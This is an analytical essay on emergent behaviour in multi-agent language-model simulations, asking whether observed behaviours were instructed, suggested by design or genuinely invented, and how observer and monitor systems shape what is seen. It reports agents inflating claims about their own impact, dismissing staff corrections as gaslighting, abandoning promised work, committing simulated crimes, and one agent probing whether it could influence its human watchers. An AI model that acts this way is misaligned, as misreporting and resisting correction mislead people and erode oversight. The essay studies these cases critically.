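In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) also used selection, but their agents had memory and could reshape the land. The agents could also reprogram robots by sending them messages. The researchers report that the agents developed simple forms of agriculture, tool use and communication.

The evidence for agriculture is mainly a series of snapshots from a run with 128 agents and 32 robots. The agents formed diagonal bands of altered land and travelled along them. At the same time, energy use rose sharply, and the robots, which moved along the same bands, did more to make the land fertile. Later the bands collapsed and energy use fell.

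The researchers measured energy use and the robots' activity, and both fit their description of farming. But the land's average fertility stayed roughly constant in runs with fewer than 256 agents, and tended to fall in runs with 256. If this was agriculture, it improved particular places for a while and not the land as a whole. Any message sent to a robot rewrites its program, so an agent can reprogram one by accident, whereas the term "tool use" suggests that agents programmed the robots for a purpose. The paper's most impressive robots patrol, carry agents or fertilise large areas, but the researchers designed these by hand to show what is possible in the world.

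To study communication, Lu and colleagues measured how much an agent's actions would change if the messages it received changed slightly. This sensitivity generally rose over time, but it stayed near zero with 256 agents. Such sensitivity shows that messages could influence actions, but not that they meant anything. The clearest sign of selection is that agents in all but the smallest populations soon came to eat almost constantly.

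The researchers warn that results can vary "wildly" with the starting conditions, and they suggest disabling components such as communication to see what difference each one makes. Until someone does this, the farming episode is best treated as a single observation.

### A fixed model with a growing memory

In *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), the residents of Smallville all used a version of ChatGPT whose weights stayed the same, and there was no training or selection during the simulation. Each resident instead had a changing memory stream, a dated list of things it had observed, thought and planned. The stream began with a short biography that the researchers had written.

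The list soon grew too long to fit into a prompt, so the program had to choose which memories to include. It gave every memory a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory. The language model rates the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10. It gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. To score relevance, the program converts the memory and the current situation into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. It then rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

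Suppose Isabella, who works at Hobbs Cafe, has only three memories when she sees her friend Maria come in. The raw values below are invented, and the rescaled values are in brackets.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Importance | Relevance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning a party with Maria | 24 (0.48) | 6 (0.67) | 0.80 (1.00) | 2.15 |
| A friend's break-up | 48 (0.00) | 8 (1.00) | 0.40 (0.20) | 1.20 |
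| The refrigerator is empty | 1 (1.00) | 2 (0.00) | 0.30 (0.00) | 1.00 |

The memory of the party ranks first, although it is neither the newest nor the most important. If the prompt had room for only one memory, it would contain this one, and the model might well have Isabella mention the party to Maria.

Recency is counted from the last time a memory was retrieved, so retrieving a memory raises its recency score for the next search. Memories of a party that keeps coming up in conversation therefore stay near the top of the list. This is how an agent can keep an intention for days even though its model retains nothing between calls.

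Two other processes add to the memory stream. The first is reflection, which starts when the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150. This happened two or three times a day. The program prompts the model for questions that the agent's latest 100 memories could answer, retrieves memories relevant to those questions, then prompts the model for general conclusions and stores them as "reflections". For example, Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a student agent, to choose someone to spend an hour with. The agent picked the neighbour it ran into most often when it had only observations to work from, but with reflections about Klaus's love of research it picked Maria, who was also doing research.

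The program also asks the model for a daily plan and breaks it down into periods of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus would have lunch at noon, then again at 12:30 and 1. The plans go into the memory stream too, so text the model wrote in the morning can guide what it writes in the afternoon.

### The Valentine's Day party

The best-known episode in Smallville began with a goal the researchers supplied. They gave Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at the cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. They also wrote into Maria's biography that she had a crush on Klaus. Isabella invited friends and customers, and Maria helped her decorate. Maria then invited Klaus, and five agents, including Maria and Klaus, arrived on time.

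The invitations, the decorating and the date were unplanned in the sense that they were not in the text the researchers supplied. But inviting people and decorating a room are what one would expect from a language model trained on text about many parties. The coordination is more striking, since it could have failed if agents had forgotten the invitation or gone elsewhere at five o'clock.

The most obvious place to look for a goal in an agent like Isabella is the text. If someone deleted the party from her memories before she told anyone about it, the model would have little reason to bring it up again. A user can also add a goal by posing as an agent's "inner voice". When a user told John, the town's pharmacist, that he was going to run for election, John decided to run and told his family.

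The agents' goals may also come from the training their model went through before it was used in Smallville. Park and colleagues suspect that this training, which teaches models to follow instructions, explains why their agents spoke so formally. An agent that behaves helpfully, or keeps proposing shared projects, may likewise be showing a tendency that its model learned from an earlier reward. So reward may have influenced the agents' behaviour even though the simulated world provided none.

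"Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior" explains in a footnote that its words for what the agents do are shorthand and do not imply genuine agency. In the main experiment, 100 people ranked how believable the agents' answers to interview questions were. Memory, reflection and planning all made the answers more believable, but the experiment did not establish whether the agents pursued goals.

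### Hide-and-seek with inherited playbooks

*AgentGarten* (2026), an October technical report from MirroS, returns to hide-and-seek with agents that learn only through text. A pretrained model plays as one hider against one seeker. It sees the world through generated images and acts by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, the agent in each role reviews what it did and adds lessons to a playbook of notes, which may include code. The next agents start a new conversation with those notes.

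The playbooks started empty. By round 4, hiders were moving panels to build shelters, and by round 10, seekers were using ramps to cross walls. At five games per round, these milestones took at most 20 and 50 games, compared with roughly 25 million and 100 million in 2019.

The report's abstract presents this as a large gain in learning efficiency, but its discussion warns against treating the numbers as a direct ratio. The 2019 agents started with random weights and had to learn that objects can block a view. A pretrained model starts with information about what walls and ramps are for, and mainly has to learn how to move them. Its training data may even have included descriptions of the 2019 experiment, which had been public for seven years. The task instructions didn't give these agents the solution, but calling their behaviour "unplanned" means less when the model could already have contained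 the solution.

It is also hard to tell how much the playbooks contributed. *AgentGarten* describes a single recorded run of hide-and-seek, and a seeker might have managed to use the ramp in its fiftieth game without inherited notes. Running the same number of games with empty playbooks would help answer this.

The report also describes tests of the method in four other worlds, with four rounds in each. Two cars that had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge took 71 seconds in the first round and 41 in the last. A wheel loader in a quarry scored 30, then 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100. Results in all four worlds were better in the last round than in the first, which is encouraging, but each round was a single episode, and the loader's scores show how much results can vary between episodes.

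In all these worlds, the researchers still set the main goal by giving every agent a task file stating what to achieve. The playbooks in the four additional worlds could add smaller goals, because they recorded what an agent had tried, what it still doubted, and what the next agent should test. An agent that carries out such a test is pursuing a goal set by an earlier agent rather than by the researchers.

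## Observer modes: watching a world without changing it

To trace an agent's goal to its source, researchers need a record of what the agent did and need to know whether making the record changed anything. An observer mode lets people or programs watch a running world, or replay its record, without acting in it. To judge how closely a setup fits that description, researchers can ask what the observer can see, whether it watches live or afterwards, whether the agents can notice it, and whether anything it produces goes back into the world.

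In TerraLingua, being2 tried to steal 20 energy from being12. Someone watching a map of the grid might have seen only two agents close together. The full log would also have included being2's private note about its earlier theft, and a program reading that log could have labelled the episode as aggression. A visitor allowed to add things could have left a written warning for being12, but the rest of the record would then describe a world the visitor had changed.

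| Way of watching | What it can see | When | Can agents notice it? | Does anything return to the world? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectator's view | Movements, public messages and texts | Live or in replay | Only if someone tells them | No |
| Full log | Private memories and every action as well | Usually afterwards | Only if someone tells them | Only if the operators act on it |
| Automated observer | Whatever parts of the log its program supplies | Live or afterwards | Only if they can read its output | Only if its output reaches agents or people who can act |
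| Visitor who may add things | Whatever the site displays | Live | Yes, through the additions | Yes |

In the research version of TerraLingua, an observer called the AI Anthropologist reads the logs from outside the world, so its judgements can't influence the agents. *TerraLingua* contrasts this with systems in which a model's judgement of what is interesting determines what happens next, which makes it hard for a researcher to separate the agents' own tendencies from the effects of that judgement. The team also published its data with an interactive viewer, so others can explore the same runs without affecting them.

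### How the AI Anthropologist reads a run

The AI Anthropologist is a set of prompts for two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet first reads one agent's log, which records the agent's action, message, private note and observations at each step. It looks for events, which happen at a single step, and behaviours, which last longer. The researchers supply eight tags for events, such as "kill" and "exchange", and twelve for behaviours, such as "foraging" and "submission".

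For each tag, the model must give the relevant steps, a confidence score from 0 to 10 and an exact quotation from a message or artifact. It is instructed to omit the tag if no quotation exists. After a second prompt, the model audits the tags by comparing each one with the log and passing, revising or rejecting it. The audit can remove false alarms, but it can't add tags that the first reading missed.

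The quotation rule makes it harder for the model to invent events, but it also makes talkative agents more likely to be tagged. Being2 sent no message with its theft, so a strict reading of the rule would leave the theft untagged unless another agent complained about it or it was mentioned in an artifact. The model is also instructed to merge similar events into one entry, so an agent that steals ten times may receive the same single tag as one that steals once. Tag counts therefore don't measure how often agents did something. The program's own tally of actions is a better guide.

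Next, the program looks for groups. It builds a network in which the link between two agents reflects all their interactions over the run. Seeing each other adds 0.1 to the link, a message 0.5, a gift of energy 1, an exchange of artifacts 5, and being parent and child 10. A theft counts as −1, but the program ignores the minus sign when grouping agents. Ten thefts can therefore link two agents as strongly as one birth or 20 messages.

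The program finds communities in this network by first giving every agent its own label. Agents then repeatedly pick up labels that are common among their neighbours. Agents that end up sharing a label form a community, and an agent can keep more than one label. Since the links cover the whole run, a community may include agents whose lives never overlapped. Sonnet tags and audits the combined log of each community, using a separate list of tags such as "coalition formed", "punishment" and "voting".

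The choice of weights can affect the findings. In the version with unreadable artifacts, the program found 16.6 communities on average, more than in any other version, and the paper concludes that shared artifacts support larger, more cohesive groups. But agents in that version couldn't exchange artifacts, so their network lacked one of its strongest kinds of link. Their populations also lasted longest, which gave them more time to form separate groups.

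Sonnet also scores each new artifact for novelty, from 0 (repeats an existing pattern) to 5 (takes a completely new direction). Sonnet has access to all earlier artifacts and their scores, but it doesn't compare artifacts from the same step. The final score is the average of five attempts, which reduces random variation but not a bias that all five share.

This score depends heavily on timing. An artifact at step 0 that read "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 because there was nothing to compare it with, while an offer to cooperate at step 1 scored only 1. As a run goes on, new artifacts must differ from a growing list of earlier ones, so the share that are novel should fall.

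That may explain part of the paper's results. Artifacts with an average score above 4.2 made up 1.06 per cent of the total in the abundance version, 0.21 per cent in core and 0.12 per cent in the version with unreadable artifacts. The paper attributes the high share in abundance to noisier writing, and the low share with unreadable artifacts to agents having no earlier work to recombine. But run length alone could produce the same order, since the abundance populations died out soonest and those with unreadable artifacts lasted longest. The creative version doesn't fit this explanation, because its runs were very short and its share was only 0.19 per cent. However, its five runs produced roughly 960 artifacts, so that share is only about two artifacts.

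Haiku then identifies the earlier artifacts that each new or edited artifact descends from, and these links form the paper's chains of artifacts. For each one, Haiku receives the text, the writer's reasoning, what the writer could see and remember, and a list of possible ancestors to choose from. An artifact that summarises several others would count as a descendant of them all.

The version with unreadable artifacts provides a partial check on this step, because it should contain few real links. Haiku found far fewer links there, even when the researchers included low-confidence ones. This is encouraging, although that version's chains were surprisingly long.

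### How far to trust the labels

The model can also tag what the paper calls emergent phenomena, which include specialisation and strategic planning in a single agent, and division of labour, collective memory and institutionalisation in a group. Findings about these phenomena are the most interesting in the paper but the least checked. The prompt requires only a list of tags and a one-sentence comment, with no quotations or confidence scores, and the audit covers only events and behaviours. The paper's finding that collective memory and division of labour were weakest with unreadable artifacts therefore relies on unaudited tags.

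A similar problem affects the claim that agents built institutions. Haiku sorts artifacts into four categories (information, coordination, institutions, and rules or government) and must choose the most complex one that fits. The paper says that the AI Anthropologist identified certain artifacts as institutions because they lasted and shaped the behaviour of many agents. But the prompt in its appendix gives Haiku only an artifact's name and text. These could show that someone had written a "Collaboration Wiki" with a list of contributors, but not whether those agents had contributed anything.

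*TerraLingua* states that the study compared the AI Anthropologist's analyses with human assessments, but it gives neither the results nor the number of assessors. The paper acknowledges that the model can misclassify events. Without a rate of agreement, readers can't tell how often this happens.

Researchers could check the tags for births, gifts and thefts without human assessors, because the program already records every such event. In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues checked a classifier's deception flags against the world's own records and could confirm only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed world.

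The fixed list of tags is another limitation. It makes different runs comparable, but it is in tension with the paper's case against fixing measures in advance. The researchers did include an "unexpected" tag, which the model can explain in its own words, but it applies only when no other tag fits. Tags such as "creativity" and "cultural norms" are so broad that a new religion and a new rule about sharing food could both end up under "cultural norms".

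Finally, one language model is judging what another wrote. The agents used a DeepSeek model, so Claude was not assessing its own family's work. But both models learned from human documents, in which a "protocol" or a "hub" is usually something people use. The AI Anthropologist compared one community's linked artifacts to "academic publication and citation". That may accurately describe how the artifacts referred to one another, but it also suggests that readers checked and used the work. Human assessors might make the same assumption, so even close agreement with them wouldn't be enough to show that agents used the artifacts. Researchers would also need to check whether agents behaved differently after reading them.

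### Watching and taking part in the public TerraLingua

In the public world, the AI Anthropologist works while events are still unfolding. According to the world's web page, *TerraLingua*, visitors who switch to Observer Mode see the world through an AI observer that continuously monitors every agent and writes its life story. The page doesn't suggest that agents can read these stories, but visitors can, and they can also write artifacts and create agents, choosing each agent's name, motivational prompt, personality and model. The AI Anthropologist could therefore affect the world indirectly, for example if a visitor read its account of a feud and created an agent to end it.

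The world's operators have intervened too. Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) describes how staff planted a mock scripture with six commandments about ranking well with language models. It parodied search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of getting web pages to appear high in search results.

Only eight agents read the original text, but later generations expanded it into more than 2,550 numbered practices. One sect claimed that appeals to mercy raised a text's ranking by 68 per cent. A faction of 675 agents calling themselves Destroyers then burned 98.6 per cent of the accumulated scripture in about 1,200 steps. The surviving text told readers to treat language models as they would treat humans, by telling the truth, showing their work and respecting consent.

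The staff supplied the subject, the numbered rules and the religious tone, so the agents didn't invent their doctrine about language-model rankings unprompted. The sect, the purge and the ethical code are better candidates for unplanned behaviour, but Cognizant doesn't report what motives visitors had written for the Destroyers or their ancestors. Its statement that "none of these behaviors were designed" may be true of its own staff, but it would need to examine the visitors' prompts before saying the same of the visitors.

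The same difficulty applies to bad_troll, an agent that stole 20 energy from a newborn neighbour and left a message boasting about it. If a visitor created bad_troll, that visitor also chose its name. In the research version, an agent's name appears in the first line of its system prompt, where a name like this could easily encourage a model to cause trouble. Cognizant gives more useful background on a lineage of poets, whose founder had a name but no personality instructions.

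Planting a text can still be a good way to study how ideas spread. The staff knew the scripture's original wording, so they could see how far later versions had moved from it. But planting it made the episode an experiment, and one without a control, because there was no second copy of the world without the scripture. A person also planted Omar Khayyam's *Rubaiyat*, a collection of Persian poems, and only five agents ever read it. The scripture had only slightly more first readers, eight, so their number probably doesn't explain why it spread so widely.

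Agents may also behave differently because they suspect that they have an audience, and Cognizant reports that some wrote about researchers watching them.

### Emergence World's invisible agents

Emergence World uses four language-model agents that its residents can't see. They maintain the world and act only when something triggers them. Akkil and colleagues call them "invisible agents", but at least three of them affect what the residents can do.

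The Town Hall Administrator checks proposals for clarity and duplication, and can ask an agent to explain its proposal. If a proposal wins 70 per cent of the vote, the administrator carries it out. This may mean amending the constitution, adding a tool, removing a resident or changing important settings of the simulation.

In the mixed world, residents proposed a new agent called Lux v1.07. The Town Hall's record listed the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for the arrival, with a welcome protocol and a published letter to the newcomer. The administrator updates the status of proposals, so a mistaken entry by the administrator may have encouraged these preparations. Akkil and colleagues list an agent's claim about Lux as confirmed misinformation, but depending on the timing, that agent may have been repeating the Town Hall's record.

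The Blog Review Agent, a language model, rejects blog posts that are too short, poor in quality or missing an illustration. Residents can restore a need called Influence by publishing posts, and the researchers added the reviewer to stop them from doing so with low-effort writing. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the reviewer's standards part of the environment. The Claude world's total of 193 blog posts includes only those the reviewer approved, so it depends on these standards as well as on the residents' inclination to write.

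A Code Review Agent must likewise approve any tool that residents create. Only two such tools came into use across the five worlds. Akkil and colleagues don't say how many the Code Review Agent rejected, so it is hard to know whether residents rarely tried to make tools or rarely succeeded.

The News Reporter Agent is the closest of the four to a pure observer. At the end of each day, it reviews events and conversations and writes a newspaper. If residents could read it, a language model's account of the day would influence what they did next. Akkil and colleagues call the newspaper "a shared narrative record" but don't say whether residents can read it. The residents' prompt has no section for it, and none of the 60 most frequently used tools opens it. This suggests the newspaper is mainly for human readers, although a less frequently used tool might open it.

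The system agents probably don't explain why the five worlds turned out so differently, because the platform supplies the same ones to every world. They matter more for the claim that the residents governed themselves, since a system agent carried out every decision the residents passed.

### A field observer in AI Village

The research initiative AI Digest launched AI Village, which gives language-model agents real computer tools instead of a simulated town. It began with four agents working two hours a day and grew to 27 working eight hours a day. Each agent has its own virtual computer, and they communicate through a group chat, email and shared documents. They spend one to three weeks on each goal, such as reducing global poverty, and every few weeks they can choose their own goals. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file.

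In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes following the Village's daily runs as an outside field observer. An observer in this position can notice changes that are hard to see in one agent's log. During the poverty project, the agents built a tool for checking who qualified for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents treated the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and stored that claim in memory for future messages. By the end, they were telling people that the charity's staff used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

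A program that tagged only the last message might well have labelled it deception. Kozobarich's account suggests that the claim grew as agents repeated and added to what they had stored. But she reports selected episodes without counts, and she describes the Village as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment, so her essay can't show how often claims grow this way.

The Village's staff also intervened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised to make progress and then stopped, in one case 80 minutes early, and staff eventually had to add an automatic reminder for idle agents. Any assessment of an agent's persistence should therefore account for how many reminders it received.

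Corrections from staff didn't always work as intended. Agents once spent a day searching for a document that didn't exist, and when humans told them so, they took this as gaslighting. One of the agents later wrote a history of the Village praising the group because it "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

Something similar happened in a game where agents had to find saboteurs. The group voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day, an administrator explained that the failure had been real, but the agents let their vote stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". The staff had hoped to correct the agents' view of events, but the agents had to interpret the staff's messages too, and in this case one agent misremembered what had happened.

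Kozobarich doesn't say whether members of the public could also write to the agents during these episodes. This matters because a stranger's message could start a project or a rumour just as an agent's could. The Village's agents also work online, so one of them could find her essay and read how earlier agents had dismissed the staff's corrections. Her observations would then have entered the agents' world even if she had never messaged them.

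## What "unplanned" means: instruction, suggestion, opportunity and invention

The log of a simulated town can record which agent set a building on fire and what it wrote in its diary beforehand. Working out how much of the idea came from the designers takes further analysis, because designers can contribute to a behaviour in several ways without instructing an agent to do it.

Suppose an agent burns down the bakery. A map of the town would look the same in each of six cases. The prompt may have told the agent to start the fire. The prompt may instead have cast the agent as the baker's bitter rival, with no mention of fire. The agent may have had an ordinary role, but a list of actions that included burning a building. It may have earned ten coins for every vacant plot. It may have had no such reward, only a box of matches and an underlying model trained on many novels in which ruined men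 burn what they have lost. Or the designers may have provided no way to start a fire, and the agent discovered that an oven left on all night ignites the flour sacks beside it.

The table arranges these degrees of planning roughly from the designers' most direct contribution to their least.

| Degree | What was there before the agent acted | Evidence that places a behaviour here |
| --- | --- | --- |
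| Instructed | A direction to do it | The wording of the prompt |
| Suggested by a role | An identity or aim that the behaviour suits | Agents with that role do it more than agents with other roles and the same model |
| Offered as a named tool | An action with that name | The list of tools and their descriptions |
| Paid for by the world's mechanics | A benefit that follows from it | The program's rules grant the benefit, and the behaviour becomes rarer when researchers remove it |
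| Familiar from training text | A pattern the model met in training | The same model produces the pattern in an unrelated setting, such as a short story |
| Invented | Only the parts, which the agent combined in a way no designer foresaw | A list of expected behaviours, written before the run, does not include it |

A behaviour can belong in several rows at once. Theft in a poor town may be a named tool, a source of income and a stock event in fiction. Researchers then have to vary each separately to learn which mattered.

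Familiarity is the hardest to rule out, because language models train on descriptions of almost everything people do. Invention needs the strongest evidence. Box surfing in hide-and-seek is a fairly good example, because it surprised the environment's designers. A list of expected behaviours written in advance would be better evidence than their surprise, because people are often surprised by things they would have predicted if asked.

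Bans have no separate row in the table. A rule against arson shows that the designers had thought of arson, and that they disapproved of it or wanted agents to think so. The designers of Emergence World write that the tools for punching, stealing and arson exist to create "genuine moral dilemmas", and that they wanted to observe whether agents would use them.

### Five towns with the same rules

Every agent in Emergence World has four needs, each on a scale from 0 to 100. An agent restores Knowledge by doing research, Self-Care by resting at home, and Influence by doing things that affect the town. Energy falls constantly, and an agent whose Energy reaches zero dies. To restore Energy, an agent has to go home and spend ComputeCredits, the town's currency.

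Each agent starts with three credits. At regular intervals, agents present their recent achievements at a landmark called Victory Arch, and their peers vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits to one another or steal them. A theft takes all the victim's credits, up to ten.

A Town Hall proposal needs the support of 70 per cent of all agents, not just those who vote. The proposer counts as a supporter, so in a town of ten a proposal needs six more votes. The town's constitution begins with five articles.

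The ten names and roles were the same in every town. They included Mira, a behaviour analyst; Flora, a resource strategist; and Anchor, a conflict mediator. The towns differed in the models that ran these characters, and their 15-day histories were very different.

| World | Survivors | Crimes | Voting | New constitutional articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals | 32 |
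| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 10 proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 | 59 proposals | 15 |

The crime totals, apart from the 237, come from the web page where Akkil and colleagues first presented the study. The numbers of proposals for the Grok and mixed worlds come from IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days*. The crimes counted are mainly punches, thefts and arsons, so the Claude world's total of zero doesn't mean that its agents never lied in speech.

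The Gemini row suggests that crime alone did not destroy the Grok town. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* attributes the town's collapse to crime, reporting that the agents spent their time hurting one another instead of earning energy. Ten Grok agents committed 183 crimes in about four days, and ten Gemini agents committed 683 in 15 days. Both work out to about 4.6 crimes per agent per day, though the Grok rate would be somewhat higher if it counted only agents that were still alive. Yet all the Gemini agents survived, presumably because they recharged in time.

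The voting rules may also help explain the Claude world's 98 per cent approval rate, along with the agents' agreeableness. A proposal passed automatically once it had six votes in favour, and agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal. If voting closed at the sixth vote in favour, most proposals received six such votes and up to three agents never had a chance to object.

### Why the mixed world has two crime totals

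News reports, including the one from IBTimes UK, count 352 crimes in the mixed world. The researchers' later paper breaks the violations down by agent, and its total is 237: 158 acts of what appears to be violence, 24 thefts and 55 arsons. The difference of 115 crimes is unexplained.

The two documents may define crime differently. The paper's measure covers only successful punches, thefts and arsons. In the project's code repository, Akkil and colleagues also list intimidation under public order. Intimidation, failed attempts or both could account for the other 115.

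The record of Kade, a Claude agent in the mixed world, contradicts the simplest version of this explanation. The breakdown lists one act of violence and two thefts for Kade, but elsewhere the paper describes that act of violence as a threat, so the smaller total already includes at least one intimidation. The arson counts for Flora also differ, with 28 in the breakdown and 56 in the paper's narrative. A recount of the tool logs, which the researchers say they are releasing, would settle the matter.

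Until someone does this, the count of 237 is more useful for finding out who did what, because it comes with names. The count of 352 is better for comparing towns, because it comes from the same page as the other totals. By either count, the mixed world had more crimes than the Grok world and far fewer than the Gemini world.

### What the designers wrote in the prompt

Akkil and colleagues introduce the project with the slogan "No scripts. No resets. No fixed outcomes." The prompt that every agent received, which the designers published, contains a good deal of direction. The slogan is true in the narrow sense that no line of the program makes Mira burn anything.

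The passage on Influence matters most. Besides publishing posts and getting proposals accepted, an agent can restore its Influence by asserting "social dominance" through physical interactions, and the prompt lists punch, intimidate, kiss, flirt and hug as examples. An agent with low Influence therefore reads that punching someone would help before it reads the warning, in the next sentence, that physical violence is criminal.

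The section on money lists theft alongside earning, spending and giving. The designers call theft illegal and risky, and warn that it may damage relationships "if you get caught". But according to the tool's description, the victim and anyone nearby will know who did it, so getting caught is certain.

The prompt doesn't mention arson. The warning is in the description of the arson tool, which calls arson an extreme criminal act and says an agent should use the tool only if its character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model playing a character could take this as a ban or as a cue to commit arson, depending on what has happened to the character.

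The study's designers say the prohibitions reach agents through the constitution, the prompt and the tool descriptions. But none of the constitution's five original articles forbids violence, theft or arson. They cover amendments, the duty to take part in public life, the need to prove one's contributions, changes of identity, and credits. The published text warns against violence and theft in two of the three places, and against arson in one. Akkil and colleagues also list deception and hoarding among the explicit prohibitions, but neither the prompt nor the original constitution contains a rule against them. The repository mentions a separate manifesto for agents, which may contain the missing rules.

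Each agent's role ends with a "north star", a long-term aim. In the repository's summary, Anchor "sparks honest debate", but in the prompt it is told to manufacture "productive conflict" and to create real stakes through physical confrontations, among other means. Blackbox gathers intelligence and uncovers hidden patterns in the summary, but in the prompt it is told to turn information into leverage, weaponise secrets and take what it can. Kade takes risks that others avoid. Flora uses her resources to build loyalty or destabilise rivals. The conflicts in these towns would surprise someone who had read only the summaries much more than someone who had read the prompt.

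The designers also pushed agents to act by warning them that empty talk makes Energy and Influence fall faster, and by telling them to hug, kiss and flirt because these gestures are more memorable than words. At the end of the prompt, they gave every agent the ultimate goal of living, exploring, thriving and finding fulfilment.

### Violence

The first fight in the Grok world broke out within hours. Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor punched back with a promise to "punch the complacency out", echoing its role description, which calls complacency the enemy. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor over stagnant pitches and tax evasion, then stole Anchor's credits. Her threat also echoed her role, which is to track who is stagnating and to push for taxes and penalties.

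This violence belongs near the top of the scale. It was a named tool, the prompt offered Influence in return, and Anchor's role came close to requiring it. Checking the logs could establish whether the program actually raised an agent's Influence after a punch, but the agents had reason to expect it either way.

According to Live Science, the project's researchers instead think the agents were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. That may explain the Gemini agents' crimes, which accumulated over two weeks, but it doesn't fit the Grok world, where five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day.

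The prompt does not explain why the agents preferred punching. Hugging, kissing and flirting appear in the same list and are legal, so an agent that only wanted Influence could have relied on them for the whole fortnight. The preference must have another source, such as the roles, the model's training or a quarrel that had already begun.

Roles alone don't explain the violations well. In the mixed world, Gemini 3 Flash ran Anchor, Flora and Mira. Anchor, the only one of the three whose role calls for physical confrontation, committed three violations, while Flora and Mira committed 216 of the town's 237. Anchor took far fewer actions than they did, but its violation rate was also lower, at 0.6 per cent of actions compared with 3.1 per cent for Mira and 7.8 per cent for Flora. If the role text had been the main cause, the ranking should have been closer to the reverse.

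### The romance of Mira and Flora

Mira and Flora became the study's best-known characters because they appeared to fall in love. According to SAN, each tagged the other as a romantic partner in the mixed world. Antena 3 says the romance went well until the pair began to despair at how their town was governed.

This romantic behaviour is among the most heavily planned of the behaviours in the news coverage. In the prompt, the designers told agents to kiss and flirt, listed both as ways to restore Influence, and urged any agent with strong feelings about someone to show those feelings physically. They also supplied a menu of 20 relationship labels, including rival, best friend and romantic partner. Two agents that followed the instructions and then chose the closest label for the result would produce the same record.

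Once the agents had chosen the label, the program helped to preserve it. An agent's prompt lists its relationships, with the type of each bond, the level of trust and the reason for it. The prompt therefore included the partner on every turn, and continuing the romance was consistent with it. SAN also reports that the label linked the two agents' long-term memories. The published list of tools includes one for sharing memories, but any two agents in the same place can use it, whether or not they are a couple.

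The designers left open who would pair up with whom and, more interestingly, what the couple would do together.

### Arson

Antena 3 names the town hall, the seaside pier and the office tower among the buildings that the couple burned. In the breakdown by agent, Flora committed 28 arsons, Mira 25 and Anchor the only other two in the mixed world. According to the researchers' account of Flora's campaign, the burning grew from three buildings on day 4 to 12 on day 12.

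Arson was less planned than punching. Agents had a named tool for it, but no role mentions fire, and the prompt doesn't list arson as a way to restore any need. A fire empties a building and closes it for four hours, but earns the arsonist no credits. The closest thing to a suggestion is in the tool description, which makes an exception for characters driven to revenge or chaos.

SAN's news coverage attributes the crimes to hunger, which is a poor explanation for burning a pier. In its account, trust broke down, the agents concluded that they couldn't earn enough energy within the rules, and crime rose steeply. Theft is the only one of the three crimes that brings in credits, so if hunger were the main motive, one would expect a lot of it. Thefts make up 20 of the couple's 216 violations, and arsons 53, though a hungry agent may not need to steal often, since a single theft can bring in up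 to ten credits.

Familiarity is a better one. Lovers who turn against a corrupt town and set it on fire are a common plot, and SAN itself compares the pair to Bonnie and Clyde. Researchers could test this easily by giving Gemini 3 Flash a summary of the town's first three days as the opening of a short story and asking it to continue. If the couple in the story also set fires, the arson would be due less to life in a persistent world than to story patterns the model had learned. Emergence World's designers still would not have planned it, but it would hardly be an invention.

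### Mira's vote for her own removal

Antena 3 reports that Mira, overcome by guilt, broke up with Flora and killed herself, leaving the message that they would meet in the permanent archive. This may refer to the town's archive, where agents can publish records. Akkil and colleagues write that she died by casting the decisive vote for her own removal, which she called "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence" in her diary.

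"Suicide" is a misleading word for Mira's vote for her own removal. Removing an agent takes the support of 70 per cent of the population, so her decisive vote means that other agents had already brought the proposal to within one vote of passing. Akkil and colleagues don't say who proposed it, or whether it would have passed anyway.

Of the four behaviours, her vote for her own removal owes the least to the designers. They created the opportunity by making removal by vote possible, and the constitution requires every agent to vote and to use independent judgement. But nothing in the published prompt encourages an agent to vote against itself. Her role as behaviour analyst doesn't suggest it, the mechanics don't reward it, and it conflicts with the prompt's ultimate goal, which is to live and thrive.

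That makes it unplanned in a fairly strong sense, but not new. Atonement and noble sacrifice are as common in fiction as doomed love. By then Mira's prompt presumably contained a record of fires, a failed relationship and a town that wanted her gone, which would make either one an obvious dramatic choice for her next action.

Akkil and colleagues report that Mira also began testing whether her billboard posts could influence the humans who were watching, which may be the study's best candidate for invention. They say they "did not explicitly program" the awareness behind these tests. Her role included running social experiments and the billboard was a named tool, so only the choice of subjects was hers.

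### Behaviour that went against the instructions

Some of the less noticed results fit the designers' text less well than the crime and romance do. The prompt tells agents to weigh each proposal critically and not to vote for everything, but the Claude agents voted for nearly everything. Their laws, however, often followed the text closely. On the first day, Flora proposed an inaction tax that would take credits from stagnant agents, which is almost a paraphrase of her role. If the punches in the Grok world count as suggested, so does this tax, even though it looks like good government rather than disorder.

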